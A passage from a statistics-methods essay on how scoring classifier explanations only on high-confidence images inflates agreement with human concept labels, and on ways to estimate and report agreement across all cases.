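Models can also be certain about cases that divide people. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight image classifiers on each of two datasets whose test images were labeled by multiple people. CIFAR-10H has images of everyday objects and animals, with about 51 raters per image, and FER+ has images of facial expressions, with up to 10. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images, all eight models gave the same answer while people were divided.

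The CIFAR-10H figure exaggerates the conflict, because a single dissenting vote out of 51 counted as disagreement. If every rater had a 2% chance of clicking the wrong answer on any image, all 51 would agree only 36% of the time, which is the share Singh and Pakrashi observed. The FER+ figure is more convincing, since random mistakes matter less with 10 raters and facial expressions are often open to interpretation.

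A majority vote would hide nearly all of this division. On the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images where the models were unanimous and people were not, the models' answer differed from the official label only 8 times.

Singh and Pakrashi also measured how much human doubt a filter on model confidence removes. They used a disagreement score that is 0 when all raters choose the same label and 1 when their votes are spread evenly over every label:

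| Dataset | Coverage at 95% average model confidence | Human disagreement, all images | Human disagreement, kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 84.0% | 0.075 | 0.057 |
| FER+ | 49.1% | 0.247 | 0.156 |

Keeping only the cases on which the model was confident lowered human disagreement by about a quarter on CIFAR-10H and by over a third on FER+. Model confidence is therefore related to how clear people find a case, but the confident cases still include many that people find unclear. Researchers who filter by model confidence cannot assume that they have also removed the doubtful concept labels.

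### From labels to explanations

Apart from the test of where the bird model finds its concepts, these studies compare one label with another, and none of the texts or images came with an explanation of the model's answer. But a human concept label for an unclear image is less reliable whether researchers compare it with a model's answer or with an explanation.

Disagreement between people limits how high an agreement score can reasonably go. If two people agree about "webbed feet" on only 65% of the unclear photographs, an explanation that matches one of them 65% of the time does as well as a person would. A low score on unclear cases is therefore weak evidence against the explanations, and researchers who drop these cases have a point that the labels are too noisy to use. More annotators per photograph would reduce that noise without discarding the photographs.

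When a language model and an annotator label the same text, they face the same ambiguity and tend to struggle on the same cases. The size of the resulting difference between clear and unclear cases does not carry over to explanations, because an explanation describes what the model did, which can be definite even when the input is ambiguous. For example, a classifier might ignore the feet in a blurred photograph of a bird and rely entirely on the water behind it. A faithful explanation would then fail to match the label "webbed feet". Dropping the photograph would raise the agreement score by removing a case in which the model did not use the human concept.

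### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. To evaluate a diagnostic test, they compare its results with a more reliable reference, such as a biopsy. The test's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of patients without the disease who test negative. Both can depend on which patients the study includes.

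*Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) explained why tests that looked excellent in early studies often disappointed later. One example was a blood test for bowel cancer that measures a protein called CEA. Early studies concentrated on patients with advanced cancer, who tend to have high CEA levels. The test did worse when researchers included patients with early cancers or with other diseases that raise CEA. Researchers now call such errors spectrum bias, because the patients in a study cover too little of the spectrum that doctors see.

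Later researchers measured the effect by comparing studies of the same tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds ratio from the earlier discussion of colliders, but with correct and wrong test results instead of matches and mismatches.

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) analysed 218 evaluations of medical tests. Studies that recruited known patients and a separate control group reported diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those from studies of the patients a clinic would normally test (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, tripling the odds ratio is like reporting 87% for both.

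Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, repeated the analysis with 487 studies. Those that compared severe cases with healthy people had diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high, enough to raise both sensitivity and specificity from 80% to about 90%. This estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.6 to 37.3) and does not establish any inflation by itself. Selection could also lower measured accuracy. Studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms, had odds ratios about half as high (interval 0.3 to 0.9).

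Comparing severe cases with healthy people is much like testing on a concept dataset that keeps only images on which annotators were certain. Both leave out cases where a sign is faint or something else looks like it. A test of "red beak" on such a dataset would include vivid red beaks and plainly black ones, but few orange beaks or red ones in shadow. The bias is therefore likely to be in the same direction, but the factors of 3.0 and 4.9 are for medical tests and don't show how large it would be for explanations.

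In medicine, a biopsy can often settle whether a patient with borderline symptoms has cancer, so researchers can include that patient and still score the test. But there may be no further fact that settles whether an orange-red beak is orange or red, so better reference labels would have to record that people disagree.

A medical test can itself give an unclear result, such as one between "positive" and "negative". Leaving out these results is like filtering by a model's confidence. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 72 of them, negative for 8 and inconclusive for 20. The test's sensitivity is 72 / 80 = 90% if the inconclusive results are left out, but it detects only 72% of all the patients with the disease.

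*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) recommends reporting inconclusive results separately for patients with and without the disease. It distinguishes invalid results, such as those from a spoiled blood sample, from valid results that fall in the uncertain range. A laboratory can repeat an invalid test, but a valid inconclusive result is part of how the test performs. By the same reasoning, researchers testing explanations can drop a corrupted image file, but they should include a sharp photograph of an ambiguous beak.

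## Estimating and reporting agreement on all cases

Including unclear cases takes more labels, which a team cannot always get. The team can still estimate agreement on all cases with a few extra labels or even none, but the fewer it collects, the more it has to assume about the cases it did not score. The first method below requires the fewest assumptions.

### Scoring every case, or a random sample of the excluded ones

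If a team can score every case, the population score is a plain average and needs no correction. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every response in tests of written reasoning whenever a program can do the checking. With human labels the obstacle is cost, though it is sometimes smaller than it seems. Oikarinen and colleagues paid $0.004 for each crowd worker's judgement of an image. At that price, three judgements on each of 600 excluded images would cost $7.20 for one concept, or about $800 for the 112 concepts in the standard bird dataset. Specialists cost far more; in *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) cite rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

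If scoring every case is too expensive, the team can score a random sample of the excluded cases. Take the earlier example of 1,000 images, in which the filter keeps 400 and explanations match human labels on 360 of them. The team draws 60 of the 600 excluded images at random, has people label them, and finds 33 matches.

Horvitz and Thompson published the general rule for such samples in 1952. Each scored case counts as 1 divided by its chance of being scored. The kept images were certain to be scored, so each counts once. An excluded image had a 10% chance, so each sampled one counts ten times:

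estimated matches = 360 × 1 + 33 × 10 = 690

estimated population score = 690 / 1,000 = 69%

The only uncertainty about these 1,000 images comes from the 60 sampled ones, which stand for 60% of the total:

margin = 0.6 × 1.96 × √[(0.55 × 0.45 / 60) × (1 − 60/600)] = 7.2 points

The margin is 7.7 points for a claim about future images of the same kind, because the 1,000 images are a sample. The selection gap is 21 points with the same 7-point margin, so 60 extra labels are enough to show that the gap is real. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 112 labels, and reducing it to 3 points would take about 233.

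The team could have estimated the population score more precisely with the same 460 labels if it had not started with the confident images. A random sample of 460 from all 1,000 images has a margin of error of only 3.1 points. A team that wants the population score should therefore draw its sample before filtering.

The sample has to be random, because annotators who pick the excluded images that are easiest to read are filtering again. Some images can have a higher chance of being selected than others, as long as each image's chance is known and above zero. This is how Oikarinen and colleagues could concentrate on informative images and still estimate a correlation over all of them.

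The weights also work for scores that are not averages over cases. The team estimates the four counts for all images, then computes kappa from those:

| Images | Both present | Only explanation | Only annotators | Both absent | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kept | 100 | 20 | 20 | 260 | 90% | 0.76 |
| 60 sampled from the excluded | 12 | 14 | 13 | 21 | 55% | 0.08 |
| All 1,000, estimated | 220 | 160 | 150 | 470 | 69% | 0.34 |

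Each count in the last row is the kept count plus ten times the sampled count. The 95% interval for the overall kappa runs from about 0.19 to 0.49, well below the 0.76 on the kept images. To estimate a correlation, Oikarinen and colleagues apply the weights first to the average concept label, then to the spread of the labels, and finally to the correlation itself.

### Bounds when nobody can score the excluded cases

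A reader of a published paper may know only its coverage and its subset score. Those two numbers still limit what the population score can be. It is lowest if none of the excluded cases match and highest if all of them do:

lowest = coverage × subset score = 0.40 × 0.90 = 36%

highest = lowest + share excluded = 36% + 60% = 96%

These bounds hold whatever the excluded cases are like, but they are wide. Their width equals the share of cases excluded, so a larger sample narrows them only if coverage also rises. At 95% coverage, the same 90% subset score would put the population score between 85.5% and 90.5%.

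Pan and Pan's arithmetic data can be used to check these bounds. GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of the problems correctly and complied on 58.1% of those, so its compliance across all problems must lie between 29.9% and 78.4%. The actual figure was 50.7%.

Even wide bounds can show that a ranking based on the kept images may not hold overall. Suppose one explanation method matches human labels on 90% of the 400 kept images and another on 80%. The first method's population score lies between 36% and 96%, and the second's between 32% and 92%. The second method could therefore be well ahead overall, despite being 10 points behind on the kept images.

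A researcher can narrow the bounds by assuming more. If explanations match on at least half of the excluded images, and no more often than on the kept ones, the population score is between 66% and 90%. Both parts of this assumption can fail. The heat maps of the vision transformer tested on chest radiographs hit the marked region less often on the findings the model flagged than on the rest. When a filter acts as a collider, agreement among the excluded cases can fall below chance.

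Bounds are also useful when annotators cannot judge some cases in a random sample. Suppose they cannot judge 6 of the 60 sampled images, and explanations match on 30 of the other 54. The match rate in the sample is then between 30/60 and 36/60, so the estimate for all images is between 66% and 72%, before accounting for sampling error. Dropping the 6 images would give 69%, but this is only right if they match at the same rate as the other 54.

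### Reweighting the kept cases

Inverse-probability weighting tries to estimate agreement on all cases without labels for the excluded ones. Like Horvitz and Thompson's rule, it divides each included case's value by its chance of inclusion, but the researcher estimates that chance, here the chance of passing the filter, from recorded variables such as a difficulty rating. If only a fifth of hard images pass, each one that passes counts five times.

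Two of the earlier invented datasets show how this can succeed or fail. In both, the filter keeps 400 of 1,000 images, the subset score is 90%, and the population score is 69%.

| | Difficulty explains the whole gap | Difficulty explains part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy images, as a share of all | 48% | 50% |
| Agreement on kept easy images | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement on kept hard images | 45% | 75% |
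| Reweighted score | 69% | 85% |
| True population score | 69% | 69% |

The reweighted score averages the agreement rates for easy and hard kept images, weighting each rate by that difficulty level's share of all images. It is exact in the first dataset because excluded images match as often as kept ones of the same difficulty. In the second dataset, excluded images match less often than kept ones, by 20 percentage points among easy images and 30 among hard ones, so the reweighted score is 16 points too high. Researchers cannot tell from the kept images alone which situation applies. Pan and Pan had scored every problem, so they could see that reweighting removed only part of their gap.

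Even when the method works, it costs precision. In the first dataset, only 40 hard images passed, and each has to stand for 13. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

effective number of labels = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The 400 labels here have an effective sample size of about 135. Pan and Pan's weights varied much less, with a maximum of 3.83, so their 515 correctly answered problems had an effective sample size of 472.

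A hard confidence threshold causes a more serious problem. If the filter requires a confidence of at least 95%, an image at 80% has zero chance of passing. Reweighting by confidence would mean dividing by that zero, and no kept image can represent the images at 80%.

A researcher can avoid the zeros by basing the weights only on difficulty. But this assumes that confidence is unrelated to agreement among equally difficult images, and a researcher who believed that would have had little reason to filter by confidence.

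Changing the filter to pass every image above the threshold and a random tenth of the others solves the problem, because each image then has at least a 10% chance of being included. This is the same approach as the earlier random sample of 60.

### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman developed another approach in the 1970s. A typical use is estimating what people would earn when wages are recorded only for those who work. People who expect low pay may choose not to work, so the recorded wages are unrepresentative. Heckman's correction models both who works and what they earn.

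It has two steps. The researcher first models each case's chance of passing the filter, using all cases. From that chance comes a number, λ, which is 0 when a case is certain to pass and grows as passing becomes less likely. The second step adds λ to a regression of the score on its other predictors, using only the kept cases. In the simplest version, without other predictors, the equation is:

average among kept cases = average among all cases + c × λ

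λ = height of the standard normal curve at z / chance of passing

Here z is the point on the curve with that probability to its left, and c measures how strongly selection is related to the score. If c is 0, the filter does not bias the average.

Suppose a team measures how much heat maps overlap with marked regions and divides its images into two batches at random. To save money, it sets a stricter confidence threshold for the second batch:

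| Batch | Coverage | λ | Average overlap among kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Second | 20% | 1.40 | 0.66 |

Since the batches are random, their averages over all images should be equal apart from chance. The difference in overlap must therefore come from the difference in λ, which gives c = 0.08 / 0.76 = 0.11. The estimated average over all images is then 0.58 − 0.11 × 0.64 = 0.51, which the team can calculate without scoring any excluded images.

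The first batch alone would give one equation with two unknowns. The batch number supplies the second equation because it affects whether an image passes but has no effect of its own on overlap. Heckman's method requires a variable like this. If the second batch also had sharper images, some of the rise from 0.58 to 0.66 would come from sharpness, and the corrected average would be wrong.

Such variables are hard to find after the fact. Sharpness, object size and the number of objects all affect a model's confidence, but they probably affect agreement too. Without a suitable variable, the method can still produce an estimate, but the estimate depends on the exact shape of λ's curve. That curve is close to a straight line over much of its range, which makes λ hard to separate from the ordinary effects of the same variables.

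The standard version of the model also assumes that the unexplained parts of selection and of the score follow a joint normal distribution. A match coded as 0 or 1 cannot fit this assumption, so it needs a different version. If confidence was recorded, a researcher could simply fit a line to overlap and confidence above the threshold and extend it below. Like Thorndike's correction, this assumes that the relationship stays linear below the threshold, where nobody has checked it.

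### Many machine labels and a few human ones

Newer methods have a machine label every case and use a small number of human labels to correct for its mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version and traces its simplest form to an estimator from survey statistics.

Suppose people label a random 200 of the 1,000 images for "water", and an image model labels all of them. On the 800 images without human labels, explanations match the machine's labels 76% of the time. On the other 200, they match the machine's labels 75% of the time and the human labels 68%. The machine labels are therefore 7 points too favourable:

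estimate = 76% − (75% − 68%) = 69%

The estimate stays unbiased even if the machine labels are badly biased, because the 200 human labels are used to measure that bias. Better machine labels only make the estimate more precise.

The gain in precision can be small. If the human and machine labels differ on 30 of the 200 images, the margin is 6.1 points, compared with 6.5 from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) points out that inaccurate predictions can even make the interval wider than human labels alone would, and adds a tuning parameter that reduces their influence. In the example, the best setting gives the machine labels 55% of their full weight and lowers the margin to 5.3 points, as if people had labelled about 300 images.

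Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that when machine labels far outnumber human ones, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between human and machine scores. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25%, and one of 0.9 saves 81%. They compare machine translation systems, so the scores they correlate are differences between two systems on the same text. A team could similarly compare two explanation methods on the same images.

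Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on datasets with known answers. They needed 189 human labels instead of 449 to reach a conclusion about how common spiral galaxies are. Across six such problems, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%. Treating the machine's predictions as true labels produced narrow intervals that did not contain the right answer in any application. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) similarly warns that counting predictions as real labels while planning a study makes it look large enough when it is not.

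The method assumes that the human-labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the claim is about. If people label only the confident images, the correction measures the machine's bias on those images, which may differ from its bias on the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover labelled samples with a different mix of cases, but only if the weights that correct for the difference are known and every kind of case in the target population can appear in the labelled sample. A hard confidence threshold violates the second condition here too, because it excludes every case below it.

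### Using confidence to decide what people label

Confidence scores can help choose which cases humans label without excluding any. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had a language model label every text and then state how likely its label was to be right. As human labels came in, they trained a second model to predict the language model's error from its stated confidence. They gave each text a chance of being labeled by a human that was proportional to the square root of that predicted error.

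For a yes-or-no label, a person would be six times as likely to check a text with a predicted error rate of 36% as one with a predicted error rate of 1%. If the chances of a check were 30% and 5%, each human correction would count 3.3 times for the first text and 20 times for the second. People rarely check texts on which the model is confident, but those texts stay in the estimate.

Gligorić and colleagues used this method to estimate five quantities, such as the share of news articles that lean left. They used 500 human labels, and matching their precision with human labels alone would have taken 30% to 319% more. Spreading the human labels evenly and giving the machine labels full weight did worse in all five tasks, and in two of them did worse than using human labels alone.

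When only the machine labels were used, intervals that should have contained the right value 90% of the time did so between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the task. The 0% was for headlines about global warming, where the estimate was also in the wrong direction. Yet the language model agreed with people best on this dataset, with a kappa of 0.57. A good agreement score therefore does not make it safe to replace human labels with machine labels in a later analysis.

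The method requires the texts to be representative and the researchers to control which ones annotators label. If annotators skip the hardest texts, the weights are wrong. The estimate can be valid even if the stated confidence is inaccurate, but misleading confidence can make the estimate less precise than it would be if the labels were spread evenly across the texts.

Metric Match, a method from Unell and colleagues, estimates how well a language model's ratings correlate with human ones. It draws 20 random subsets of the texts and computes the model's agreement with other language models on each. People then label the subset whose agreement is closest to that on the full set. The resulting estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, but compared with using a single random subset, the method reduced the average error by 18.7%, or the number of labels needed by 32.5%.

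Metric Match selects a subset that resembles the full set, unlike a confidence filter. It depends on roughly the same texts being difficult for the other language models as for people. If those models make the same mistakes as each other, the subset can match the full set on machine agreement and still misrepresent human agreement.

None of these experiments compared explanations with concept labels. The statistics still apply, because a match with a human label is a quantity that can be averaged, but the methods may not reduce the number of human labels needed by as much. That reduction depends on how well a machine can predict the human label, which is likely to be hardest on the unclear images that a confidence filter excludes.

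### Which cases published studies describe

A reader has to know which cases a score describes before correcting it. Pan and Pan (October 2026) reviewed 18 papers on written reasoning and looked for this information in the definitions, results and appendices. They recorded it separately for each analysis because one paper can use several sets of cases. Bogdan and colleagues, for example, kept only correct answers in one analysis but balanced right and wrong answers in another.

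Filtering on correctness and filtering on agreement select different sets of cases. Tutek and colleagues' filter compares the model's answers with and without written reasoning, so it would keep a case in which both answers were wrong but matched. Chen and colleagues kept cases in which adding a hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, which could be right or wrong depending on the hint.

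Selection can also happen when researchers build a dataset. Mittal and Arike started from reasoning traces in which people had marked every step as correct, then damaged the traces to test whether language models would notice. Their filter is stricter than one that checks only the final answer, because it also excludes traces that reach a correct answer through a faulty step. Wang and colleagues filtered for correct answers in their training data but not in their test cases. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, among others in the review, averaged their main measures over all samples.

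The phrase "filtered for quality" could describe most of these choices, so a report needs to specify what the filter was applied to and at what stage. The review does not estimate how common filtering is, which would require a systematic sample of the field.

### What to report

Pan and Pan advise researchers to state which cases a score covers and to give both the subset score and the population score when they can estimate both. If they cannot score the excluded cases, they should state the filter and the limits of the measurement. For explanations and human concepts, a reader would need:

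- what had to pass the filter, the threshold, and whether the team chose it before seeing any agreement scores
- the coverage, as a count and a percentage
- the subset score and the population score, with an interval for each, or bounds if the team scored no excluded cases
- the four counts behind each score, so that readers can compute kappa or any other measure
- how the team counted cases that it could not score
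- agreement at several levels of coverage, including 100%

Percent agreement alone is not enough, because it depends on how common a concept is, and a filter can change that. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models annotated the same answers, and in one category they agreed on a high percentage because each marked nearly every answer "false". Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.118 across all categories and never reached 0.5. Studies do not always report both scores. In the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), 13 studies gave an agreement rate but only 10 gave kappa.

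Agreement at several levels of coverage shows how much a result depends on the threshold. The running example might look like this:

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 95% |
| 95% | 40% | 90% |
| 80% | 70% | 77% |
| None | 100% | 69% |

On a graph of these figures, agreement would fall steadily as coverage rises. A flat line would mean that the filter hardly mattered, and a rising line would mean that it was excluding the model's better explanations. A team that has labelled only a sample of the excluded images can draw the same graph with weighted counts, though the points at high coverage will have wider margins of error.

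### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

With the figures above, a team could report 77%, 90% or 95% agreement for the same explanations. If it picks the highest score after seeing the results, it will choose the threshold with the largest selection gap. That score will also tend to be too high even for the kept cases, because which threshold scores highest depends partly on chance.

The second bias occurs even if the filter has no real effect. Suppose explanations match human labels 70% of the time at every level of confidence. A team has 100 labelled images and tries five thresholds, which keep the most confident 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 images. Each score is 70% on average, but the scores vary by chance, especially when few images are kept. The highest of the five is about 75% on average. A team that reports only the highest score will seem to have found that explanations match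 human labels more often on confident images.

More data shrinks this bias. With 1,000 images and the same five coverage levels, the highest score averages about 71.5%. Trying more kinds of filter increases the bias, since a team could search over model confidence, activation strength and annotator certainty, as well as the threshold for each. A standard confidence interval around the highest score doesn't account for this search, so it will contain the true value less often than it should.

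The simplest remedy is to set the confidence threshold before computing any agreement scores, for instance to the one a deployed system already uses. If nobody knows a sensible threshold, the team can choose one on half of the labelled images and report the score on the other half. Either method removes the bias from picking a threshold that scores well by chance, but not the gap between confident cases and all cases, so the team still needs to report the score on all cases.

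### A corrected claim

The claim "explanations match human concepts in 90% of cases" leaves out nearly everything on the list. With the counts from the random sample, and assuming the team fixed its threshold in advance, it could write:

> On the 400 of 1,000 test images where the classifier was at least 95% confident, explanations matched annotators' labels for "water" 90% of the time (kappa 0.76). We chose the confidence threshold before scoring any explanations. Based on a random sample of 60 of the other 600 images, we estimate that explanations match on 69% of all 1,000 images (95% interval 62% to 76%), with a kappa of 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49).

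The claim is limited to one concept because the team tested only one. If the team had scored none of the excluded images, it would instead have to state in the last sentence that agreement on all 1,000 images could be anywhere from 36% to 96%.
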